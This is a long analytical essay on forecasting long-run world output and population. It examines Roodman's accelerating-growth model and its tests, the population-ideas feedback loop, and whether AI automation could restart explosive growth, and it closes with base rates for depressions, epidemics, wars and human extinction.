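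Yakovenko's forecast already looks too low. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's and gave a population of 8.062 billion for 2023. Growth of 0.8% a year would bring that to about 8.26 billion in 2026, above his predicted peak and four years before he expected it. His formula also implies growth of only 0.4% in 2026, about half the UN's rate.

World population could still peak before the mid-2080s, when the UN expects it to. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that found world fertility is probably below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. But a population with many young adults can keep growing for decades after fertility drops that low. Yakovenko wrote that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings, so a delay of that length can't count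 against them, even though it would be the most useful test available.

His review of earlier work shows how easily such dates change. Johansen and Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with explosion years of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three gave reasonable fits with slightly different exponents. Sergei Kapitza, another physicist, predicted in 1996 that the number of people added each year would peak around 2007. After the peak had passed, he changed the year to 2000.

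### Roodman's quantile tests

No published forecast of output is as old as the 1960 curve, so Roodman tested his model against the historical record. For each step, he found where the recorded GWP figure falls within the model's range of outcomes. In the earlier example of the step from 1 to 200 CE, the recorded figure is near the 20th percentile, or quantile 0.2, meaning the model gave about a 20% chance of an outcome that low or lower.

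If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100. Each should also be unrelated to the one before, because shocks in the model are independent of each other.

Roodman used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the percentiles were evenly spread. The test measures the largest gap between the actual spread and a perfectly even one. His preferred fit passes with a p-value of 0.489, so a correct model would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The same fit fails the test of independence with a p-value of 0.007. A correct model would produce a relationship at least this strong between successive percentiles only about seven times in a thousand.

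A model can pass the test for evenly spread percentiles and fail the other because the first test ignores the order of the percentiles. If they were all high for a century and then all low for a century, they could still be evenly spread overall. Roodman warns that the model may have passed only because there were few observations. It fails both tests on the larger set, which includes annual data after 1950.

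The next table, calculated from Roodman's published parameters, shows where the pattern comes from. The calculation uses a simple approximation for the percentiles and omits the small depreciation term, so his exact values will differ slightly. Each row covers the period since the previous figure in his series.

| Step ending in | Median growth per year in the model | Recorded growth per year | Approximate percentile |
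|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 66 |
| 1870 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 74 |
| 1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 98 |
| 1940 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 87 |
| 1950 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 28 |
| 1960 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 95 |
| 1970 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 92 |
| 1980 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 67 |
| 1990 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 44 |
| 2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% | 35 |
| 2010 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 35 |
| 2019 | 6.2% | 3.5% | 23 |

Output during early industrialisation was higher than the model predicted, and its percentile in the predicted distribution rose with each observation up to 1913. From 1960 onwards the percentiles fall. Roodman says growth failed to accelerate as much as predicted. That is more accurate than saying growth has been below prediction for 60 years, because by this calculation growth was more than twice the model's median in the 1950s and 1960s and fell below it only in the 1980s.

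The parameters behind these percentiles come from a fit to the whole record, including the years being tested, so the test is not strictly out of sample. Roodman therefore refitted the model for each observation, using only earlier data and allowing for uncertainty in the parameters. The earliest fits often failed for lack of data, but the fits became stable around 1500. Output is still high relative to the model's predictions in the first century of the industrial revolution, and low in every observation since 1960. The later observations are probably low because a forecaster in 1960, who had just seen industrial growth take off, would have expected more acceleration than the full record now supports.

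The population version of the model passes the test of even spread comfortably, with a p-value of 0.795, but fails the test of independence even more clearly than the GWP version does.

### The growth the model expects today

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the preferred fit against recent growth. Leaving out the depreciation term, the fit's growth rate before noise is s·Y^B. With s = 0.000147, B = 0.552 and 2019's output of Y = 73,640 (in billions of 1990 dollars), that rate is 0.071, or about 7% a year. This is about twice the world economy's recorded growth at the end of the data, which averaged 3.5% from 2010 to 2019 and was 2.9% in 2019.

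Starting the time-left formula from the 3.5% average of the 2010s moved the explosion year from 2047 to 2071. Starting from 3%, which is closer to the rate recorded in 2019, moves it to 2079. Roodman reports neither of these later dates, which are calculated from the published parameters. Both assume that growth began to accelerate immediately. If growth stays at 3%, the explosion year becomes one year later with each year that passes, and the same calculation done in 2026 gives 2086.

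Something similar happened to Roodman's own forecast when he extended the data from 2000 to 2019. The median wait shortened by only three years, from 31 to 28, although 19 years had passed.

Growth has not picked up since then. In the OECD's 2025 scenarios, world potential output is currently growing about 2.9% a year. If actual output has grown at that rate since 2019, GWP in 2026 is about $90 trillion in 1990 dollars, and the equation now predicts growth of 8%. The model's median forecast for 2026, starting from 2019, is about $123 trillion.

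Totals can hide this, as they did for population. Starting the preferred curve from output in 1960 gives about $50 trillion for 2019, but recorded output was $74 trillion. By that measure the world economy is still ahead of schedule, as Umpleby said of population in 1987. But output has grown more than fivefold since 1970. With a B of 0.552, that should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5. Instead, growth was slightly slower in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

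### How much 60 years should count

For a model in which growth depends on size, the slowdown's share of the record should be measured in doublings of output rather than years. World output doubled 3.1 times between 1960 and 2019, a fifth of all its doublings since 10,000 BCE, even though those sixty years are only 0.5% of the 12,000-year record. They are also the best-measured years, and the only ones with an economy anywhere near today's size. The ancient figures help show how growth responded to size when output was below $1 trillion, but not whether it still responds that way at $70 trillion.

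A defender of the curve can point out that growth has stalled before and recovered. In Roodman's series, output stays at $88 billion from 200 to 500 CE, around 40% below the roughly $150 billion that the preferred curve would have reached. The recent lag is similar in size, with output in 2019 at about half of what the same curve gives when it starts from 1980. The comparison is fair in principle, but the ancient stall is based on a few rough population estimates that could easily be wrong by more than the shortfall.

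The model's large noise term also limits how much slow growth can count against it. At today's output, a typical random deviation is 10 percentage points a year, so a decade of 3% growth is lower than the model expects but not very surprising. The last four percentiles in the table are all below 50, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Output of $90 trillion in 2026 would be at about the 15th percentile.

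The evidence against Roodman's model looks stronger when the model is compared with a rival forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects each decade to repeat the growth rate of the decade before, give or take two percentage points. For the four steps from 1980 to 2019, this forecast gives the recorded growth rates about six times the probability density that Roodman's model does. If the forecaster allows an error of only one point, the ratio is about 60. The rival forecast does better mostly because growth was steady, with decade averages between 3.0% and 3.8%, while Roodman's model allowed for large swings.

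Both ratios overstate the evidence for the rival, because it is easy to propose steady growth after seeing that growth was steady. A factor of six is probably fairer. With that factor, someone who began with even odds between the two would give the curve about a 14% chance, but someone who began with strong confidence in the curve would keep a good deal of it.

The ratio is evidence only about whether the smooth curve describes the present economy. We cannot tell from the years since 1980 whether acceleration has paused or ended permanently, because either would produce decades of growth near 3%. If growth averages 3% from 2019 to 2029, the odds against the curve, relative to the steady rival, will rise by a further factor of three to seven.

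## What caused the acceleration and whether it still operates

Learning from new data whether the acceleration of growth has paused or ended would take decades. Forecasters can also ask what caused the acceleration and whether that cause still exists. The leading candidate is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

### From more people to faster growth

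The loop depends on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but every farmer can copy its design. Twice as many farms, with twice as many workers and ploughs, would produce twice as much without any new ideas. If the stock of ideas doubles as well, output more than doubles. A larger population should also have more ideas because, as Roodman notes the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960, it contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone.

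Kremer turns this into an equation by assuming that income per person stays at subsistence. P is population, A is the level of technology, and m is the share of output that goes to land, which is in fixed supply.

- Output is A·P^(1−m). Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before.
- Income per person is therefore A·P^(−m). When it rises above subsistence, more children survive, until it falls back. For income to stay constant, A must rise in proportion to P^m, so population grows 1/m times as fast as technology. If m is a quarter, an invention that raises output by 1% eventually supports about 4% more people.
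- Each person has the same chance of an idea, and each idea raises A by the same percentage. Technology therefore grows at the rate g·P, where g is a constant.

Combining these gives:

population growth rate = (g/m)·P

This is the accelerating curve with B = 1. Output is population multiplied by a constant income, so it follows the same equation. The nearly flat incomes in the ancient record only weakly support the subsistence assumption, because many of those figures are themselves assumed.

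Another piece of evidence does not rely on world totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. Davidson reports that Kremer compared five such regions and found that their technological ranking in 1500 exactly matched their population ranking in 10,000 BCE. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which may be enough to explain why Australians did not take up farming.

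### How the loop broke

The link from output to population broke down from about 1880, when families in the richest countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. It later spread to most of the world, where births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman follows Galor's explanation, in which better technology made schooling more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

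Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Population was accumulable when more food meant more surviving children. Since the transition, higher output has meant richer people rather than more people. In Kremer's equations, technology (A) still grows at the rate g·P, but population (P) no longer responds to it. If population stays constant, technology grows at a constant rate and the acceleration ends.

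This account fits the frontier economies better than the world total. Income per person at the frontier has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1900, with no upward trend. But world population growth kept rising until 1968, and gross world product grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, decades after the richest countries went through the transition. Falling death rates and catch-up growth in other countries can explain the delay, but a theory based only on ideas and births would not have predicted it.

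Acceleration might also have stopped because research became much less productive in the 20th century. Davidson tested this in several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if more output had kept leading to more people, even with the fall in research productivity that economists have observed. Growth would also have stopped accelerating after the demographic transition even if research productivity had fallen much less. He concludes that the change in births mattered more, though he considers it reasonable to remain unsure. The result also depends on how accurate the models are.

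### Two theories of what happens without the loop

The broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it then stayed so steady. The most popular explanation is semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and a growing number of researchers makes up for it:

technology growth rate = g·R/A^k

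R is research effort, and k measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate only if R grows k times as fast as A.

The usual estimate of k comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Their data for the whole United States from 1930 to 2015 give a k of about 3.1. With that value, once technology has doubled, it takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. If research effort grows by 4% a year, it supports technology growth of about 1.3% a year. If research effort stops growing, technology's growth rate falls towards zero.

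Research effort can grow faster than population while the share of people doing research rises, but that share cannot rise forever, so in the long run the theory ties growth in income per person to population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same result in a new version of the model, in which saving more or doing more research raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Under some conditions, that model produces cycles instead of steady growth. A large stock of knowledge makes new ideas so hard to find that innovation slumps and knowledge declines. Ideas then become easier to find, and the cycle repeats.

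Davidson is about 75% confident that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth, and therefore expects growth to slow this century as population growth does. Roodman is less convinced. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate.

Roodman's own theoretical model is fully endogenous, meaning that every input except natural resources depends on output. These inputs are technology, capital, population and education. Each grows when people reinvest output in it and shrinks through depreciation. In two simulations, population starts at 1 and the other three inputs start at the same low level. When that level is 0.03117, the economy barely changes for millennia and then explodes around 1800. Roodman chose the starting level to produce that date. When the level is 0.03107,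 depreciation outpaces reinvestment and the economy falls into a permanent poverty trap.

In this model, growth stays at a constant positive rate only if the parameters balance exactly, and any small departure leads to explosion or decay. The standard textbook model avoids this only by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman concludes that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. That is true within these theories, but it is a weak reason to doubt 150 years of steady growth at the frontier, for which the data are far better than for any earlier period.

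Few theories produce steady growth without such a balance. Davidson discusses a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto in which new firms keep entering the market, which spreads research spending across more firms and stops growth from accelerating. But this requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and in many industries a few firms have come to dominate.

### Acceleration when ideas get harder to find

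Bloom and colleagues found that new ideas are getting harder to find, which seems to count against any accelerating growth curve. Roodman replies that the contradiction is "somewhat more apparent than real", because research effort can grow fast enough to outweigh this difficulty if all inputs expand with output.

In Kremer's derivation, if technology grows at g·P/A^k instead of g·P, and A still rises in proportion to P^m, then B becomes 1 − k·m. Growth accelerates as long as k·m is below 1. If k is 3.1, growth accelerates unless land and other fixed inputs account for more than 32% of output.

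The same condition holds in Roodman's model, where natural resources account for 10% of output, so growth is unstable for any k below 10. His model measures research by the amount of output devoted to it rather than by the number of researchers. He recalculated the American estimate on that basis and got a k of 4.

Roodman is therefore right that the two can coexist, but a high k makes the acceleration much weaker. Solving his model without depreciation or fixed inputs gives a B of 1/(1 + k) for output. The next table applies the time-left formula to an economy growing at 3% a year in which every input again expands with output.

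| How fast ideas get harder to find (k) | Basis | B | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Value that matches Roodman's fit to GWP | 0.55 | 60 years |
| 1.5 | Roodman's illustrative simulation | 0.40 | 83 years |
| 4.0 | US research, 1930 to 2015 | 0.20 | 167 years |

Including natural resources at 10% of output lowers B in the last row from 0.20 to 0.13 and extends the time left to about 255 years. These calculations assume that people or their substitutes divide output among the inputs in fixed proportions, and that the American estimate applies worldwide. Even so, they show a tension in the case for the curve, because the 12,000-year fit implies that ideas have been getting harder to find quite slowly, while the best modern estimate of that rate is five times as high.

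### Davidson's condition

Roodman's one-variable equation has no term for population, but it implicitly assumes that all the sources of output grow along with output. Davidson therefore argues that forecasters should extrapolate the equation only if population starts growing in response to output again, or something else takes over that role. On this view, the model should be expected to overestimate recent growth, and its overestimates are weak evidence about how well it describes earlier periods.

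An exception added after a failed forecast deserves suspicion. This one is more credible than most, because the fall in birth rates is well documented and Kremer had already built it into the full version of his theory in 1993. But accepting the exception also means giving up 2047 as the explosion year. If the loop stopped working more than a century ago, the time-left formula can start only when a substitute for population arrives.

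The condition also matters only if the loop drove the acceleration. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural change around the industrial revolution. He thinks the loop was an important cause but not the only one. Someone who credits institutions or energy sources instead has less reason to expect that a new supply of researchers would restart the acceleration.

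A return to large families could in principle restore the loop, but only slowly, because the fastest sustained population growth on record is around 3% a year and children take decades to become researchers. Most of the debate is therefore about artificial intelligence.

### AI as a substitute for population

If AI systems can do the work of people, an economy can expand its workforce by building more computers. Ideas raise output, output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. The number of human workers would no longer limit this loop.

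Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, first model an economy with no new ideas, where investment pays for ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. They put the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. An investment share of 20% would then be enough. But if the brain does ten times as many calculations, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of huge demand on chip prices, both of which would raise the cost of an AI worker. Falling hardware prices would lower it.

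Growth in that model is fast but does not accelerate, because doubling every worker and machine only doubles output. Adding research brings back the condition from Kremer's derivation. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates if the inputs that investment can expand have a combined exponent above 0.68. Equivalently, if k is 3.1, fixed inputs must account for less than 32%. Today investment can't expand labour, which receives well over half of all income. If AI replaced labour completely, the remaining fixed inputs would be mainly land and natural resources.

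Recent work concentrates on a narrower loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The number of chips stays fixed, so investment does not contribute to this loop. For the loop to accelerate, each doubling of research effort must therefore more than double software efficiency, which means 1/k must exceed 1. In the American economy as a whole, 1/k is 0.32, so research would have to be much more productive in software than in the average field. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that it probably is, because AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown.

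That comparison is based on a period when people did the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a limit on applying it to AI. A million copies of a researcher working for a day may achieve far less than one researcher working for a million days, because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also requires that AI improve in both efficiency and capability. Greater efficiency increases the number of AI researchers, which the paper likens to population growth in semi-endogenous theory, while greater capability increases the range of research tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. Without efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and a fixed research population cannot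 sustain exponential growth when ideas are getting harder to find.

A software loop also differs from the historical one because it multiplies AI researchers without necessarily raising output elsewhere. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives each of three loops a chance of sustaining acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgments, but their order makes sense. Making more chips takes investment, so the chip production loop can grow with the economy, as population once did.

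*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback. Research in one field helps research in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% elsewhere is enough for explosive growth.

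### Whether history is a precedent for 30% growth

The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's report, accepted that growth had accelerated greatly but denied that this made 30% growth plausible. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and could do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on an uncertain starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In his view, history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

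Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive but replied that an economist in 1600 who used the same reasoning would have said that growth had never risen by more than 0.3 points, and would have ruled out the 3% growth that later occurred. This is a good argument against dismissing 30% growth out of hand, but it gives no reason to expect it.

Jones also considered what 30% annual growth in income per person would involve. Incomes would rise about a thousandfold in 25 years, while American incomes today are only about 100 times the level needed to survive. New equipment would have to replace almost everything in use, and owners of the old equipment and workers whose skills had lost their value would try to prevent this. Davidson suggested an easier route, in which average consumption rises from $10,000 a year to the $1 million that some people already enjoy. Output would increase a hundredfold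 with existing kinds of goods, which would take 18 years at about 30% growth a year. But the rich spend heavily on other people's time and on homes in desirable places. AI might supply much of the labour, but it can't give everyone a home in the same place.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Charles Jones's main objection was that the slowest-improving activities limit how fast the economy grows. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls these activities weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. As productivity rises in one industry, its prices fall, and people spend more of their income on things that have not improved. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. Computing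 has followed the same pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's example that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, while American growth has stayed near 2%.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate the effect of infinite productivity in tasks that account for a share c of output:

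output multiplies by (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

For software, with a 2% share of output and a σ of 0.5, the gain is 2%. For all cognitive work that people could do remotely, an estimated third of output, the gain is 19% if σ is 0.3, 50% if σ is 0.5, and 238% if σ is 0.75.

Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger gains in output from a similar model. If machines take over 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, whereas Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only tenfold. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves out the workers and equipment that automation frees, while Erdil and Besiroglu move them all to the remaining 10% of tasks, which then have ten times the resources. On that assumption, automating a third of the economy with a σ of 0.3 raises output by 78% instead of 19%. The truth probably lies between the two, since a displaced programmer can retrain as an electrician,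 but retraining takes time.

The choice of σ matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that only values below about one-third would prevent a massive increase in output, and they considered such values implausibly low because studies of capital and labour give 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that the studies' estimates are too high to use for σ, because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves.

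In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Weak links slow this loop but don't stop it, and growth accelerates for at least 50 years. If machines improve as they have in American business generally, the loop is slightly too weak for growth to explode, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

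These results rest on fragile historical measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each task was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". For American business, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

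Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The pace of automation is just as important. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation than Jones does, and therefore much faster growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu expect most of the gains to come near the end, because each remaining task becomes more valuable as machines take over the others. Slow growth during partial automation is therefore poor evidence about the effects of complete automation. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration to American business, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep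 3% of them.

### Energy, materials and experiments

Physical resources will eventually limit growth, but output may still be far below those limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight supplies about a thousand times the energy people now use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If output can rise a hundredfold before land or energy runs short, growth of 30% a year could last almost 18 years. They cautiously assume no improvement in efficiency, but they also treat all habitable land as available for building and say little about particular materials, such as the metals needed for chips and power lines.

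Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate how often new bottlenecks appear. Since farming began, growth rates have risen by a factor of about 30, or 1.5 powers of ten, and one bottleneck has appeared, when population failed to keep up. A version of Laplace's rule then gives a 40% chance of another before growth rises tenfold again. They think the true chance is much lower, because labour and capital together seem well above the 0.68 threshold. The 40% estimate is based on a single event, and counting the medieval shortage of farmland as another bottleneck would raise it.

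Governments could also block the loop by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last for decades, and point to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial methods to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers carried machines and blueprints abroad despite export bans, and skilled workers left despite laws against it. But other countries wanted Britain's machines, whereas governments that feared AI themselves would have more reason to cooperate in restricting it.

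Experiments may be the hardest limit to remove. Benjamin Jones argued that any set of facts is compatible with many theories, so researchers need new facts to choose among them, and an AI system that needed a larger particle collider would have to wait years for it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that even after AI systems take over AI research, shortages of data and of computing power for experiments may slow software progress. Software experiments are quick to repeat, but a trial of an anti-ageing drug has to last as long as its patients take to age. If σ is as low as Jones and Tonetti think, growth in the whole economy will depend more on the slow fields than on the fast ones.

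## Estimating base rates of collapse and extinction

Catastrophes can reverse economic growth, but they vary greatly in size. A forecaster therefore needs separate rates for deep depressions, events that kill a noticeable share of the world's people, the collapse of states or civilisations, and human extinction. Depressions, plagues and state collapses are common enough that forecasters can estimate their rates by counting past cases. Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters have to infer its rate from how long our species has survived.

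### What the GWP series leaves out

The GWP series is a poor record of past catastrophes. In Roodman's figures, world output falls by only about 4% between 1300 and 1400, and population by about 3%, even though the Black Death struck in that period. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) compiles death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC, and its central figure for the largest, the Black Death, is 137.5 million.

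That toll is probably too high to be consistent with the population series. But a much smaller toll could go undetected between two figures a century apart, because a population that loses a third of its people and then grows by 0.5% a year is back to its old size after 81 years.

The twentieth century has the same problem. A single step in the series, from 1913 to 1940, contains the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Great Depression, yet output grows by 2.2% a year over that step. Annual figures begin only in 1950, and output has fallen in only one year since then, by 0.7% in 2009. The part of the series detailed enough to show a global disaster therefore covers a period without one.

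### Depressions and the fall of states

National records provide better data on depressions. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), the economist Robert Barro counted 60 falls of at least 15% in output per person, among 35 countries over 100 years. That is a rate of 1.7% a year for each country. The 95% range would be 1.3% to 2.2% if the cases were independent, but the two world wars and the Great Depression account for most of them. The data therefore contain only a handful of separate shocks, each of which hit many countries, so the true uncertainty is much wider.

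The 1.7% is also a rate per country. World output falls by 15% only if most large economies shrink together, and a count of national depressions can't show how often that happens.

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used data on 41 ancient empires. Their lifetimes averaged about 220 years and followed an exponential distribution, which means that an old empire was as likely to end in a given year as a young one. The implied chance of ending is 0.45% a year. With 41 cases, the 95% range for the average lifetime is roughly 165 to 305 years. By contrast, Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off.

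Neither result measures how often civilisation collapses, because a state can end through conquest or merger while its people go on farming and trading much as before. The Han dynasty fell in 220 and the western Roman Empire in 476, yet in Roodman's rough estimates world population stays at 190 million from 200 to 500. Organised society has never collapsed everywhere at once. This may be partly because distant societies once had little to do with each other, so one could fail without harming the rest, but that protection is weaker now.

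### Epidemics and wars

Death tolls from epidemics are extremely uneven. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million, because a few epidemics account for most of the deaths. Such an average is of little use for forecasting, since a single record-breaking epidemic can raise it sharply.

Cirillo and Taleb describe the death tolls of the large epidemics with a power law, in which the chance of a toll above x is proportional to x^(−α). This chance falls more slowly when α is smaller, and the average toll is infinite when α is below 1. Their estimate is equivalent to an α of about 0.62.

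An infinite average is impossible here, since no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transform the death tolls with a formula that leaves ordinary tolls almost unchanged but sends a toll equal to the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020, to infinity. They fit the power law to the transformed tolls above 200,000 deaths, which covers 25 of the 72 epidemics, and then convert the result back. This gives an average of 20.1 million deaths for these large epidemics, compared with 13.9 million from averaging the recorded tolls.

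Their constants also show that the record provides little information about the worst cases. Epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths appear about once a century in the data, though many ancient ones must be missing. The fitted curve gives each of them a 1.1% chance of killing more than a billion people at the 2020 population, or one such disaster every 9,000 years. The estimate of 1/α is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Raising or lowering it by one standard error, with the curve's other constant unchanged, changes the interval to 3,400 or 52,000 years.

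Even the power law is open to dispute. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) argues that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, can produce the same pattern in these 72 epidemics. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. The two distributions are similar over the range of recorded epidemics but differ for the much larger ones that matter here.

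*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used a shorter and denser record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments have cut many later epidemics short. They measured intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population) and found an α of 0.71.

Marani and colleagues also found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so they let the rate change over time. At the rate recorded from 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should recur about every 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489. Around 1918 the interval was 91 years. If new diseases emerge three times as often as now, which they think possible within decades, the interval drops to 127 years. The 95% range understates the real uncertainty, because it accounts for errors of up to 50% in the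 historical records but not for the possibility that the fitted curve is wrong. A conventional method with a constant rate gives 235 years, well outside that range.

In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to pandemics that kill most of humanity, and estimated an average interval of less than 12,000 years between them. The 1918 influenza killed about 0.57% of the world's people a year. An epidemic would have to be almost 90 times as intense to kill half of them in one year. No data point lies near that part of the curve, so the 12,000-year estimate depends more on the formula than on data about disease.

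*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, war sizes fit a power law with an α of 0.53 (standard error 0.07). In simulations with these rates, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War was 43% per century, and such wars occurred about once every 161 years on average. A direct calculation from the fitted curve gives one every 218 years. Lowering α by one standard error shortens that interval to 127 years, and raising it by the same amount lengthens it to 375.

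The scarcity of large wars since 1945 is not yet convincing evidence that the world has become more peaceful. Only five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the odds of such a war never changed, and 62% of them contained a 64-year period with as few or fewer. The pattern would have to last about another century to become convincing.

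That result shows only that a count of wars is too insensitive a measure to tell whether the odds have changed. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* gives a separate reason to doubt a constant rate. It reports that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 also follow a power law. If so, very long gaps are more common than a constant rate implies, so a long peace is even weaker evidence that the odds have changed.

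### Estimating a rate from zero events

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates which extinction rates are too high to fit humanity's record of surviving for about 200,000 years. Simply dividing zero extinctions by 200,000 years would give a rate of zero, which is absurd.

Suppose the chance of extinction from natural causes is μ in every year. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). If μ were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion, so we can discard that rate. To find a ceiling, choose how improbable a survival record has to be before you reject the rate behind it. With a cut-off of one in ten:

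e^(−μ × 200,000) = 0.1, so μ = 2.303/200,000 = 0.0000115

The ceiling on the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 87,000. A stricter cut-off of one in a million gives a higher ceiling, which is nearly certain to hold. Both ceilings also depend on when the record starts.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Ceiling at one in ten | Ceiling at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
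| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single best guess of 1/200,002, or about 1 in 200,000 a year.

The last row is less reliable than the others because it is based only on the lineage that led to us. The genus has lasted two million years, but several of its species have died out, including *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals.

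Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared the ceilings with other evidence. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Both imply an annual extinction risk well below 1 in 87,000, although the mammal figure is above the strictest ceiling in the table. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

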